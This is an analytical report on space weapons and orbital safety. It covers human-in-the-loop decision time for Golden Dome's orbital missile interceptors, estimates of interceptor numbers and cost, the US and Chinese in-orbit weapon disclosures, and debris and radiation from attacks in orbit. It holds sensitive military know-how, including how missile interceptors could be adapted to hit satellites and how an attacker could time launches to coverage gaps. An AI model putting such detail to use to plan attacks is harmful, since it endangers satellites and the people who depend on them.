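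An interceptor can make up the lost time by flying faster, but that requires more propellant. For 2,000 interceptors evenly spaced along 20 orbits, Wright calculates that the pause would raise the mass of each satellite from 855 to 2,490 kg. If the 2,000 flew in groups of five, the groups would be farther apart, and an interceptor with the acceleration Wright assumes could not cover the distance in 100 seconds.

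The alternative is to put more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always nearer. The physicist Frederick Lamb estimates that defending the continental United States against a single solid-fuel missile would take 4,000 interceptors if the system allowed 30 seconds to assess the launch. Ten missiles fired together would require 40,000. Both figures assume one interceptor per missile and would rise substantially with more decision time (Lamb 2026, *The "Golden Dome"*).

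The pause also improves the decision. An American Physical Society report, APS (2025), defines decision time as any time after the first estimate of the missile's path that the defender can use to check what it has detected, which may be a long-range missile, another type of missile or a decoy launched to draw fire. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, a missile travels less than 10 km, too little to show much about where it is going. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which shows whether it uses solid or liquid fuel.

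Faster software cannot simply remove this wait. Wright discusses a proposal by the company Booz Allen Hamilton, whose presenters suggested that AI tracking would allow very early shots. But an interceptor fired too early needs extra fuel to correct its course as the missile's path becomes clearer, so firing early can be counterproductive. APS is somewhat more open to better sensors and machine learning gaining time, but says nobody has yet measured how much. Any seconds gained could be used to give the person longer to decide instead of to fire earlier.

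The effect of a 30-second pause depends on the type of missile. If a liquid-fuel missile burns for five minutes, the pause adds only about a third to the satellite's mass, even with interceptors in groups of five. But Wright cites US defence studies which found that designers could build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute. Even if the decision were automated, computers that needed 45 seconds to find a shot would leave less than 15 seconds for the interceptor to reach such a missile.

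### Who sets the degree of automation?

On 14 September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he added, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme and agree that people could not approve every shot in a large attack. Hundreds of missiles might be launched at once, and the system would have seconds to assign each interceptor a missile and choose which missiles to leave to later defences.

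One objection is that Guetlein describes a slider for the system's autonomy without establishing who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and which it must not take. Debris might look like a launch, and an opponent might learn what moves the slider and trigger the shift on purpose.

Other officials and experts disagree about how much the system should decide without a human. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, says it must make decisions without human input because the timelines are short (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Dan Wald, Booz Allen's director of artificial intelligence, described moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" (Defense One, 2025). Audrey Schaffer, a former White House space official, said decisions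 to destroy something should keep a human "at least on the loop" (Via Satellite, 2026, *Space Defense in 2040*).

A person on the loop might have more time than the 30 seconds before firing, because the interceptor then flies for 100 seconds or more. If it keeps a data link, an operator could order it to miss. The defence would lose the interceptor, which matters when few are within reach, but would not hit the wrong target. This works only if new information arrives during the flight and the operator isn't supervising hundreds of shots at once.

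Gopalaswamy and Dant answer their own objection by proposing that people decide in advance what the system will do, by writing its rules and rehearsing them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without a human decision at that moment. People wrote the rules for those warnings beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches.

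The comparison is weaker for weapons. A false alarm sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, while a mistaken interception could destroy another country's space rocket. Golden Dome's operators also could not practise on thousands of real intercontinental attacks, so they would depend on simulations and a limited number of tests, which might leave out the confusing cases that matter most.

Guetlein's sliding scale also has a problem with surprise attacks. They begin in peacetime, so the system would meet the first missiles at its slowest setting. If its designers had saved mass by assuming instant firing, switching to human approval would leave gaps in the defence. On Wright's figures for evenly spaced satellites, an interceptor built for instant firing could reach only about 370 km instead of 510 km after a 30-second pause, and could defend only about half of its assigned area. Real human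 control in peacetime therefore has to be designed in and funded before launch.

### Dodging and shooting

Evasion is much easier to automate responsibly than the use of force because a false alarm wastes only a little fuel. Starlink satellites dodge even when a collision is so unlikely that nearly all their manoeuvres are probably unnecessary. A weapon that fired when the probability of a threat was that low would almost always destroy a harmless satellite. However, an opponent could exploit automatic evasion by feinting repeatedly to use up a satellite's fuel or push it away from the area it is watching.

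A satellite that has lost contact needs permission to dodge, protect its sensors and keep its orbit. Permission to shoot should be treated separately, because if losing contact allowed the satellite to fire, an opponent could trigger that permission by jamming, and a broken antenna could trigger it by accident.

Speed alone rarely makes automatic shooting useful for defending satellites. If an attacker approaches at 15 km/s, hitting it seconds before impact would mostly turn it into fragments that continue along the same path. If it approaches slowly, people have hours to choose a response. A satellite's guard would need to fire within seconds only if the satellite's operators had let a possible attacker stay nearby. Operators can largely avoid this by setting a minimum distance in advance and moving the satellite before another spacecraft crosses it.

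Missile defence is the one case where there may be no time for a person to approve each shot. A human decision is possible but expensive against a single solid-fuel missile. If hundreds were launched at once, people could at best approve the general response and leave the individual shots to software.

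## How do interceptors in orbit work, and can they attack satellites?

No country is known to have a working system of interceptors in orbit to shoot down ballistic missiles. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a think-tank report, traces the idea to BAMBI (Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept), a US Air Force programme of 1961. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative revived the idea in the 1980s. Its best-known design, Brilliant Pebbles, called for thousands of small interceptors, each with its own sensors and computer to find a missile on its own. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, says high costs and technical problems plagued the initiative. The United States gave up Brilliant Pebbles in the early 1990s. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the latest attempt.

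### From launch to collision

A long-range missile spends about three minutes in its boost phase. It then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and comes down in less than a minute, according to Lamb's *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026). The boost phase is the best time to hit it, because the exhaust is very bright in the infrared and the missile has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. Interceptors on the ground or on aircraft would have to operate close to hostile territory to arrive in time, as Rehnstrom notes in a US Naval Academy study, whereas interceptors in orbit pass over it anyway.

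Once infrared satellites detect a missile's exhaust, at least two of them should see the missile from different directions to locate it accurately. Because the missile is still accelerating and may turn, computers can predict only a region it will probably pass through.

The computers then look for an interceptor that can reach that region in time. Each interceptor is already moving with its satellite at about 7.6 km/s, so in 120 seconds it would travel about 900 km along its orbit without firing. If its rocket adds 4 km/s, it can instead be anywhere within about 480 km of that point after the same 120 seconds. An interceptor directly above the missile would therefore usually overshoot, and the right one to fire is often still approaching.

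After a person or program authorises the shot, the interceptor's rocket fires, burns out and drops away. It leaves a kill vehicle, a small craft with an infrared camera called a seeker and thrusters that push it sideways. If the kill vehicle and the missile approach each other at 10 km/s and the seeker detects the missile from 100 km away, the kill vehicle has ten seconds to correct its course. Correcting an error of 1 km in that time takes an acceleration of about twice that of Earth's gravity. The seeker also has to find the body of the missile, which is much smaller and dimmer than the flame behind it.

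The kill vehicle needs no explosive because, at 10 km/s, each kilogram carries about twelve times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. A hit stops the missile from gaining speed, but the warhead may survive and fall short of its target, possibly on another country.

### Why one missile takes hundreds of interceptors

An interceptor in low orbit crosses a region 960 km wide in about two minutes, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are over oceans, or over countries that are not launching anything. A simple estimate divides the area of the whole orbital shell by the area that one interceptor can reach:

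$$N\approx\frac{4\pi R^2}{\pi(vt)^2}=\left(\frac{2R}{vt}\right)^2$$

Here *R* is the orbit's distance from the centre of the Earth, *v* is the speed that the rocket adds and *t* is the flight time. For an orbit at 500 km, *R* is about 6,870 km. With a reach of 480 km, each interceptor covers roughly 1/800 of the shell, so it takes about 800 to keep one in range of a single missile.

The number of interceptors needed is inversely proportional to the square of their reach, so halving the flight time to 60 seconds raises it from about 800 to about 3,300. For a single-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 2.8 km/s, increasing the interceptor's speed from 4 to 6 km/s cuts the number needed by more than half but doubles the mass of each, so the total mass in orbit barely falls.

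Eight hundred is also optimistic, because it puts only one interceptor in range on average. If the satellites were scattered at random, a launch site would have none in range 37% of the time. Regular spacing reduces the gaps, but each interceptor covers a circular area, and circles cannot cover a sphere without overlapping, so continuous coverage would take more than 800.

The rocket also needs about 40 seconds to reach 4 km/s when accelerating at ten times Earth's gravity, which shortens its reach by 80 km. If people take 30 seconds to decide, leaving 100 seconds for the flight, and the interceptor orbits 200 km above the point of collision, it can reach only about 250 km sideways. The number of interceptors needed then rises to about 3,000.

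Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society's 2025 study, gave a similar estimate in *The "Golden Dome"* of 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile, assuming the same 30-second pause.

Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives a much lower estimate of about 1,900 interceptors to keep an average of two in range of every point on Earth (Scoles, 2026, *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work*). That is about 950 for each one in range, not far from the simple estimate. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated that stopping ten missiles launched at almost the same time would take about 7,800 interceptors.

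| Estimate | Attack | Interceptors | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | One missile | About 800 | 120 seconds of flight at 4 km/s, one in range on average |
| Harrison | One missile | About 1,900 | Two in range on average, anywhere on Earth |
| Lamb | One solid-fuel missile | 4,000 | 30 seconds to decide |
| CBO | Ten missiles almost at once | About 7,800 | A boost phase of three to five minutes |
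| Lamb | Ten solid-fuel missiles at once | 40,000 | 30 seconds to decide |

For ten missiles, Lamb's estimate is about five times CBO's. The number of interceptors needed falls with the square of their reach, so a reach slightly more than twice as long would explain the gap. Interceptors would have that reach against a missile that burns for five minutes instead of three, because their flight time after a 30-second pause would rise from 100 seconds to 220. The gap therefore comes more from which missile the defence has to stop than from differences over physics.

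A defender needs fewer interceptors if it covers only part of the globe. Satellites in tilted orbits spend much of their time near the northern and southern limits of their paths. At a tilt of 45 degrees, they are about twice as dense over 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of North Korea, as they would be if spread evenly. But such a constellation could not reach missiles launched from northern Russia or the Arctic Ocean.

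The number of interceptors needed grows with the number of missiles launched together from one area, because interceptors elsewhere in orbit cannot reach the missiles in time. An attacker who adds one missile to such a salvo forces the defender to add hundreds of interceptors. If the attacker spreads the launches over several regions or several hours, interceptors from different parts of the constellation can intercept the missiles.

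### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for parts of the interceptor system and aims for a first test in 2028, according to the Reuters report *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), published by The Straits Times. Lockheed Martin is among the companies planning to test a prototype in orbit by then. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September that work had gone from first contract to "flight-ready hardware" in less than a year. Trevithick found no public sign that any US prototype had yet flown an interception test in orbit.

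Golden Dome as a whole is supposed to have a first operational capability by the summer of 2028 and to be complete in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The first interceptor test is due the same year as the first capability, which can therefore hardly include a useful number of interceptors. The Pentagon says it has a "defined architecture" but has not published it. On 5 December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the programme "on track" and said, without giving details, that a live-fire event had demonstrated parts of its command system.

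The official cost estimate for Golden Dome is $185 billion, which Reuters describes as covering the first ten years. CBO estimates about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Interceptors account for about $730 billion of that, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). Payload reports that CBO assumed an average of $22 million per satellite. Interceptors have to orbit low, where air drag brings them down within about five years, so a twenty-year system needs four sets of 7,800 satellites. At $22 million each, the satellites would cost nearly $690 billion, before launch and other costs.

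General Guetlein, the head of Golden Dome, told lawmakers that outside groups reach such totals by multiplying the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO described its design as "one illustrative approach", not the administration's own plan. Its total would fall sharply if the Pentagon bought fewer interceptors or much cheaper ones, but fewer interceptors would stop fewer missiles. Washington Technology reports that Guetlein has conceded the interceptors may be too costly to build.

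Funding is uncertain as well. Congress gave the programme nearly $25 billion in a special spending law, and its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that all its funding was under contract. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for only $398 million through the normal budget and $17.1 billion through another special law. Senators on the appropriations committee objected, proposing an extra $9.4 billion in ordinary funding and asking for an independent cost estimate. Guetlein warned in August that the programme was at risk if Congress could not agree on how to pay for it. The Republican Party's heavy losses in the midterm elections have made the programme's prospects even less clear.

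### Is a partial shield worth having?

Supporters of interceptors in orbit point to the weakness of the existing defence. US interceptors in Alaska and California attack warheads as they coast through space, where decoys can accompany them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, a critical assessment, cites the American Physical Society's finding that this system will not be reliable against more than the simplest attacks within 15 years. Critics treat the finding as a warning about missile defence in general, while supporters see it as a reason to strike earlier, before any decoys appear.

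A layer in orbit would also give the defence another chance to stop a missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which backs Golden Dome, describes this as the reasoning behind Reagan's original plan. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defence protects a whole country all the time. By that standard, a system that stopped an accidental launch or a small North Korean attack could be worth having even if a large attack would overwhelm it.

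The main objection to orbital interceptors is that an attacker can counter them for much less money. By CBO's figures, each extra missile in a salvo requires about 780 more satellites, which cost some $17 billion and last five years, while a ballistic missile costs a small fraction of that. The attacker could also build missiles that burn out sooner, or shoot down a few interceptors just before launching. Neighbouring interceptors would pass over the launch site within minutes, but the attacker needs only a short gap to launch.

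A small constellation has a similar weakness all the time. Wright analysed Brilliant Swarms, a proposal for lightweight interceptor satellites, and found that a 240 kg satellite would leave more than 75% of the sky at middle latitudes uncovered. An attacker can calculate when the gaps will pass overhead and launch then. Wright concludes that defences with partial coverage "offer none at all" in practice. That conclusion holds for a planned attack but is too strong for an accidental launch, which isn't timed to coincide with a gap.

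Russia and China each have hundreds of long-range missiles, and even CBO's 7,800 interceptors could engage only about ten at once. The executive order still calls for defence against such powers. Long before the system could stop their missiles, they may fear for their ability to retaliate.

### Hitting a satellite instead of a missile

In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own failed satellites with a modified Standard Missile-3, a ship-launched interceptor designed to destroy ballistic missiles. Interceptors in orbit could do the same, and attacking satellites would take far fewer of them than missile defence does.

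The biggest difference between attacking missiles and attacking satellites is timing. A missile launched without warning has to be hit within about two minutes, while a satellite's path is predictable for days, so the attacker can wait. An interceptor and a satellite in unrelated orbits at similar heights are within 480 km of each other about 1/800 of the time, or nearly two minutes a day, usually in one or two passes. Fifty interceptors would have only about a 6% chance of having one in range of a surprise missile launch, but they could threaten fifty satellites within a day or so.

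Reaching geostationary altitude from a 500 km orbit also requires a speed increase of only about 2.4 km/s, well below the 4 km/s in the estimate above. The trip would take about five hours, and an interceptor designed for a two-minute flight might fail on the way. The kill vehicle would need batteries, thrusters and guidance that last much longer than a boost-phase interception requires.

The seeker is the part of a missile interceptor most likely to need changes for attacking satellites. A sensor built to find a rocket flame may not see a cool satellite until very late, especially in the Earth's shadow. The attacker can partly compensate by using tracking data to aim the interceptor precisely from the start. A seeker that can pick out the dim body of a missile next to its flame is better suited to finding a satellite.

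A satellite's altitude helps an attacker. Boosting missiles fly low, so a seeker in orbit must detect them against the warm Earth, and an interceptor that dives too deep into the atmosphere heats up. A satellite travels above nearly all the air, and the interceptor can approach from an angle that puts cold space behind the target. A head-on approach at up to 15 km/s would leave less time for steering, but the attacker can choose a crossing path with a lower closing speed.

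Hitting a missile in its boost phase is therefore harder than hitting a satellite. A state that can do it reliably can probably attack satellites in low orbit with small changes to its interceptors, but being able to hit a satellite is little evidence that a state can defend against missiles. The threat is greater to small numbers of valuable satellites than to large constellations.

### The US disclosure of 14 September

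On 14 September 2026, Meink told a conference near Washington that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", the first time the country had acknowledged having weapons in orbit. Asked about the phrase on stage, he said it was "very well thought out" and declined to add anything, according to *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026). *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) calls his statement the Pentagon's most direct admission so far that it operates offensive systems in space.

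The United States has officially confirmed that it has weapons in orbit, but not how many or what type. Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) notes that Meink did not disclose whether they destroy their targets physically. *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the next day the Space Force spoke of defending US forces against "space-enabled attacks". That could mean attacks in which an enemy uses satellites to find its targets, and a weapon that blinded or jammed those satellites would fit the Space Force's description.

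Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested that Meink might have meant jammers in orbit. She told Smith that Russia and China have them and that the United States probably does too. Her suggestion is an informed guess, but it fits the evidence better than missile interceptors do, because the first US interceptor test is not due until 2028.

Meink explained the announcement at a defence forum in California on 5 December, saying that the United States and its allies had held back from developing space weapons but that years of Chinese tests had made further restraint "irresponsible". Meink also confirmed that the United States had tested weapons in space, again without saying which kind. Samson had warned in September that the disclosure might backfire, because China and Russia could use it to justify their own programmes and the United States depends on satellites more than anyone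 else.

### The Chinese firing from Shiyan-33

China launched Shiyan-33, a satellite about the size of a large car, from Jiuquan in Inner Mongolia on 27 March 2026. Chinese state media said it was for experiments related to exploring the space environment. US officials say it fired a weapon seven months after launch.

Reuters first made this public on 1 December, in a report that The Straits Times ran as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). Four unnamed people said China had tested a weapon in low Earth orbit in late October. One described it as part of a system that could strike another satellite with a missile or projectile. A Pentagon official confirmed the department knew of a test. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington was not aware of one and declined to say whether China had weapons in space.

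Reuters gave a fuller account on 4 December, citing three people who said that China had launched a missile from Earth and that Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile to intercept it in flight. Reuters could not establish where the missile came from, where it ended up or whether the projectile hit it. LeoLabs, which tracks satellites by radar, recorded several small changes in Shiyan-33's altitude around that time. These changes show that the satellite was manoeuvring, but not that it fired a projectile.

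The following day, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, became the first official to describe the test on the record. He said that China had used a "space-based payload for integrated air and missile defense" and had tried to mask it with a surface-to-air launch, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). The basic claim that China used a weapon from orbit therefore comes from a named US commander as well as anonymous sources. But Paparo and Meink were both arguing for more investment in military space systems, and neither released tracking data.

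Paparo's account leaves the role of the ground-launched missile unclear. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander*, points out that it may have been the target or only a distraction. China attempted a difficult interception of a missile in flight if it was the target, but otherwise the test may have shown little more than that a satellite can release and steer a projectile. Independent observers noticed that Shiyan-33's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan, in northern China, on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed a connection.

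The lack of dangerous debris does not show whether the projectile hit its target. *China tested space weapon in October* (ABC News, 2026) cites a source who said an explosive strike was unlikely because public tracking had found no new fragments. This is evidence against a satellite having been destroyed, but it is consistent with either a miss or a hit on a missile. A missile on its way up or down has not reached orbital speed, so most of its pieces would fall back to Earth within minutes.

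Reuters calls the test the first publicly known demonstration of its kind. This is accurate for an attempt to shoot down a missile from orbit, but not for firing a weapon from a satellite, since the US military said in 2020 that Russia had tested an orbital weapon that could attack other satellites. Samson told Reuters that China would face the same problem as Golden Dome, because it would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors" to cover any place on Earth. US officials also worry about the more immediate danger to their satellites, which China could attack with far fewer interceptors.

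## Which attacks in orbit cannot be undone?

Two kinds of attack do lasting damage to the orbit itself: collisions at orbital speed, which leave fragments, and nuclear explosions, which leave radiation. They therefore also harm satellites whose owners have no part in the conflict. Reversible attacks such as jamming end when the attacker stops, and the owner of a satellite with burnt-out electronics can launch a replacement.

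### What a collision at orbital speed does

Satellites at the same altitude travel equally fast, so the force of a collision depends on the angle θ between their paths. They meet at 2*v* sin(θ/2), where *v* is the orbital speed. For randomly oriented orbits, this averages four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 km/s at 550 km, as Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculate. An object of 1 kg then carries

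$$E=\tfrac12 mv^2=\tfrac12\times 1\ \text{kg}\times(10{,}000\ \text{m/s})^2=50\ \text{megajoules}$$

At 10 m/s the same object would have a millionth of the energy, so a slow collision between two satellites may damage them without producing a cloud of debris.

Engineers usually assume that an impact shatters a satellite completely if it delivers at least 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. By that rule, a 1 kg object at 10 km/s can shatter a 1,250 kg satellite if it hits the main body. If it hits only a solar panel, it may pass through and leave a hole.

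NASA's standard breakup model estimates how many fragments larger than a given size a complete breakup produces:

$$N=0.1\,M^{0.75}\,L^{-1.71}$$

Here *M* is the total mass of the colliding objects in kilograms and *L* is the minimum fragment size in metres. For 1,000 kg, *M*<sup>0.75</sup> is about 178, and the formula gives about 900 fragments larger than 10 cm (*L* = 0.1) and about 47,000 larger than 1 cm (*L* = 0.01).

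Most of these 47,000 fragments are too small to track, so avoidance software cannot steer a satellite around them. For years the US tracking network could follow only objects larger than about 10 cm in low orbit, though a newer radar has lowered that limit, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025). A 1 cm aluminium ball at 10 km/s has as much energy as a one-tonne car at about 43 km/h, enough to disable a satellite if it hits a vital part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reports more than 1.2 million pieces larger than 1 cm already in orbit.

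The formula describes an average breakup, and the number of fragments from a real one can differ several-fold. For the Chinese weather satellite Fengyun-1C, which weighed a little under a tonne, the formula gives about 880 fragments larger than 10 cm, but trackers have catalogued about four times as many.

### Why some debris lasts for weeks and some for centuries

China destroyed Fengyun-1C in 2007, in one of the four destructive tests since 2000.

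| Test | Altitude | Fragments catalogued | Still in orbit | Time for a compact fragment to fall from that altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | About 865 km | More than 3,400 | Nearly 2,500 (April 2025) | Centuries |
| United States, 2008 | About 250 km | About 175 | None | About a week |
| India, 2019 | About 300 km | About 130 | None | About three weeks |
| Russia, 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,500 | Few | One to two years |

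The Chinese figures come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which attributes almost 19% of all tracked debris to that one test. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) lists 6,904 catalogued fragments from all destructive tests in history, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) listed 2,920 in orbit, about 85% of them from Fengyun-1C. The number in orbit therefore fell by only about 5% in a year.

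Air drag explains the differences. Even at several hundred kilometres there is a trace of air, which slows a fragment and makes it sink. On a circular orbit it loses altitude at a rate of

$$\frac{dr}{dt}\approx-\rho\,v\,r\,\frac{C_DA}{m}$$

where ρ is the density of the air, *r* is the distance from the centre of the Earth, *A* is the area the fragment presents to the air, *m* is its mass and *C<sub>D</sub>* is a drag coefficient of about 2.2. At average solar activity, the air at 250 km is about ten thousand times as dense as at 865 km. A compact fragment with 0.01 square metres of area per kilogram sinks about 7 km a day at 250 km, but only about 260 metres a year at 865 km. A thin flake with ten times as much area per kilogram sinks ten times as fast, which helps to explain why about a quarter of the Chinese fragments have already come down.

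Some fragments outlast these estimates because the impact throws them into higher orbits. More than 130 days after the Indian test, the US Air Force was still tracking over 50 pieces, some of which climbed to about 1,600 km, according to The Verge Today. A fragment at 300 km needs only about 0.34 km/s of extra speed to reach that height. On every orbit, it still returns to roughly the altitude of the collision, where drag gradually lowers the orbit's highest point. The last catalogued fragment from the Indian test came down in 2022, three years later.

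Solar activity also affects how long debris stays in orbit, because it heats and expands the upper atmosphere. After the Russian test, U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) warned of more than 1,500 trackable pieces and probably hundreds of thousands of smaller ones. Shephard Media's *US, UK condemn Russian anti-satellite missile test* reported that the command expected the debris to stay in orbit "for years and potentially for decades". But most of the tracked pieces came down within a few years, during a period of high solar activity. Russia's claim that the debris posed no threat was also inaccurate, since the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter.

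The Federation of American Scientists calls the effects of a destructive test "permanent and indiscriminate". The effects of all four tests were indiscriminate, but only those of the Chinese test can fairly be called permanent.

The same calculation shows which military constellations would leave the longest-lasting debris. A compact fragment at Starlink's altitude of 550 km sinks about 12 km in the first year and falls out of orbit within a decade. The Space Development Agency's satellites orbit at about 1,000 km, where the same fragment sinks about 110 metres a year and could stay in orbit for more than a thousand years. Guowang's upper layer is higher still, at 1,145 km.

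### How fast could collisions multiply?

In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler pointed out that fragments from one collision can cause further collisions, which produce more fragments. In a shell of volume *V* containing *n* satellites per unit of volume, the collision rate is approximately

$$\Gamma=\tfrac12\,n^2A\,v_r\,V$$

where *A* is the area within which two satellites would hit each other and *v<sub>r</sub>* is their average closing speed. Doubling the number of objects quadruples the number of collisions, but only doubles the number of objects that drag removes. Above some critical density, collisions therefore create debris faster than drag can clear it. This is the Kessler cascade.

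In current models, a cascade of collisions in orbit takes decades to centuries, not hours as in films. The European Space Agency's annual report, ESA (2026), concludes that present trends "could lead to a cascade of collision events over the next centuries". Debris in low orbit would increase even if nobody launched anything again, because the objects already there would keep colliding. ESA also calculates an index of how much each object could add to future collisions. If present behaviour continues for 200 years, the index will be four times ESA's first target for sustainability, which reflects launch traffic from before the large constellations.

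Researchers disagree about how close collisions are to becoming the main source of new debris. CSET calls a 2006 warning that this would happen "increasingly correct". But ESA finds that explosions and other breakups without a collision still produce most of the fragments. NASA similarly classes 214 of the 282 breakups up to the end of 2024 as accidental explosions. Collisions are rare, but two of them, the Chinese test and the accidental crash of an Iridium satellite with a dead Russian one in 2009, together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 km.

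Simulations cited by Thiele and colleagues suggest that altitudes above 600 to 800 km are already past the critical density. A 2025 assessment by Kessler and Hugh Lewis concludes that the main Starlink shell, at 550 km, is past it too. The second finding is less alarming because drag would empty that shell within years if SpaceX stopped refilling it, which would not happen at 1,000 km.

The projections also depend on assumptions that researchers cannot check far in advance. NASA recently updated its estimate of how often old satellites and rocket stages explode, and its 200-year simulation now averages three explosions a year instead of one. In the same model, making satellites less likely to explode during their working lives reduced the final number of objects larger than 10 cm by 15 to 21%. ESA says that even if operators met the common target of successfully removing 90% of satellites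 at the end of their missions, the amount of debris would not fall.

These projections assume that peacetime behaviour continues, with accidental explosions and chance collisions. A war would add debris much faster. By NASA's breakup formula, destroying forty 1,000 kg satellites would create about 36,000 fragments larger than 10 cm, more than all the objects in McDowell's catalogue today. Forty satellites would be a small part of a constellation of several hundred, so an attacker could create this much debris without stopping the service.

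### What would happen if satellites stopped dodging?

Many long-term simulations assume that working satellites always avoid collisions. Thiele and colleagues designed the CRASH (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) Clock to show how much depends on that assumption. It estimates how soon two tracked objects in low orbit would come close enough that they might collide if every satellite stopped manoeuvring and lost control of its orientation.

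The latest published value of the CRASH Clock is 2.5 days, for 4 May 2026. The Outer Space Institute's official *CRASH Clock* page gives 3.0 days for 20 March 2026 and 164 days for the start of 2018.

To calculate it, the researchers divide low Earth orbit into shells 1 km thick and use the public catalogue to work out how many satellites, rocket stages and pieces of debris each contains on average. They apply the collision formula to every combination of objects and add up the rates. The clock's value, τ, is one divided by the total rate. The chance of at least one such encounter within a time *t* is then

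$$P=1-e^{-t/\tau}$$

With τ at 2.5 days, the chance of an encounter anywhere in low orbit is 33% in one day and 70% in three. An earlier figure of 17% a day also covered all of low orbit, though Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions—Now They Have Days* described it as the risk to an average satellite. The risk to any particular satellite is thousands of times smaller.

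The value depends heavily on what counts as a possible collision. The standard version uses a distance of 10 m between the centres of two satellites or rocket stages, 5 m between one of these and a piece of debris, and 10 cm between two pieces of debris. Many satellites would pass each other unharmed at 10 m, but Thiele and colleagues defend the choice because a large Starlink satellite is about 29 m across with its solar panels, and two tumbling ones could collide at that distance. With distances of 4.8 m, 2.4 m and 10 cm, the value rises from 164 to 701 days for 2018 and from 5.5 to 23 days for June 2025. The risk grew about thirtyfold between those dates on either definition, so the trend is much more reliable than the number of days.

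Gizmodo's *New 'CRASH Clock' Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported the clock's first published value for June 2025, 2.8 days. The researchers revised it to 5.5 days after feedback from others in the field. An uncertainty that large matters if people read the clock as a deadline.

Another objection is that the formula treats orbits as random, while operators arrange a constellation so that its satellites miss each other. Without thrusters, the satellites would take some time to drift out of that arrangement. Simulations that began with the satellites' actual orbits produced rates of close approaches within a factor of two of the formula's. But the closest-range simulation used only one set of starting positions for each of the two dates compared, in 2018 and 2025, and it left out air drag, which would disturb the arrangement. The clock also leaves out objects too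 small to track, so it overstates the time until a collision.

The clock measures how long operators would have to restore control after a failure, not how close a Kessler cascade is. At the clock's May 2026 level, if all manoeuvring had stopped for two and a half hours, the length of Starlink's outage in July 2025, the chance of a possible collision would have been about 4%. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, after which shipping continued in a damaged environment.

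A cyberattack on the collision-avoidance software of a large constellation could cause permanent damage even if the attacker intended only a temporary disruption, because satellites could collide before the operator restored the software. Solar storms can disrupt collision avoidance in a similar way. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days because the expanding atmosphere was dragging them down. In such conditions, errors in predicted positions can reach several kilometres, so it may be impossible to work out which way a satellite should move to avoid a collision.

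### Nuclear explosions and trapped radiation

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon at an altitude of 400 km, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or launched in the following weeks (Huber).

A nuclear explosion in orbit produces almost no blast wave because there is almost no air to carry one. Satellites in direct view of the explosion receive a burst of X-rays and other radiation within a fraction of a second. Slower damage comes from the radioactive remains of the bomb, which give off fast electrons as they decay. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons. They spiral along the field lines, bounce between the northern and southern hemispheres and drift around the planet, forming a belt of radiation within days. A satellite far from the explosion passes through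 this belt repeatedly, and the radiation gradually ruins its solar cells and electronics.

Danagoulian (2025) reports in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* that the Starfish Prime nuclear test increased the number of electrons in the natural inner radiation belt by several orders of magnitude. Danagoulian's figure of 10<sup>29</sup> added electrons cannot be right, because the decay of the bomb's fission products would have released only about 10<sup>27</sup> electrons even if all its energy had come from fission.

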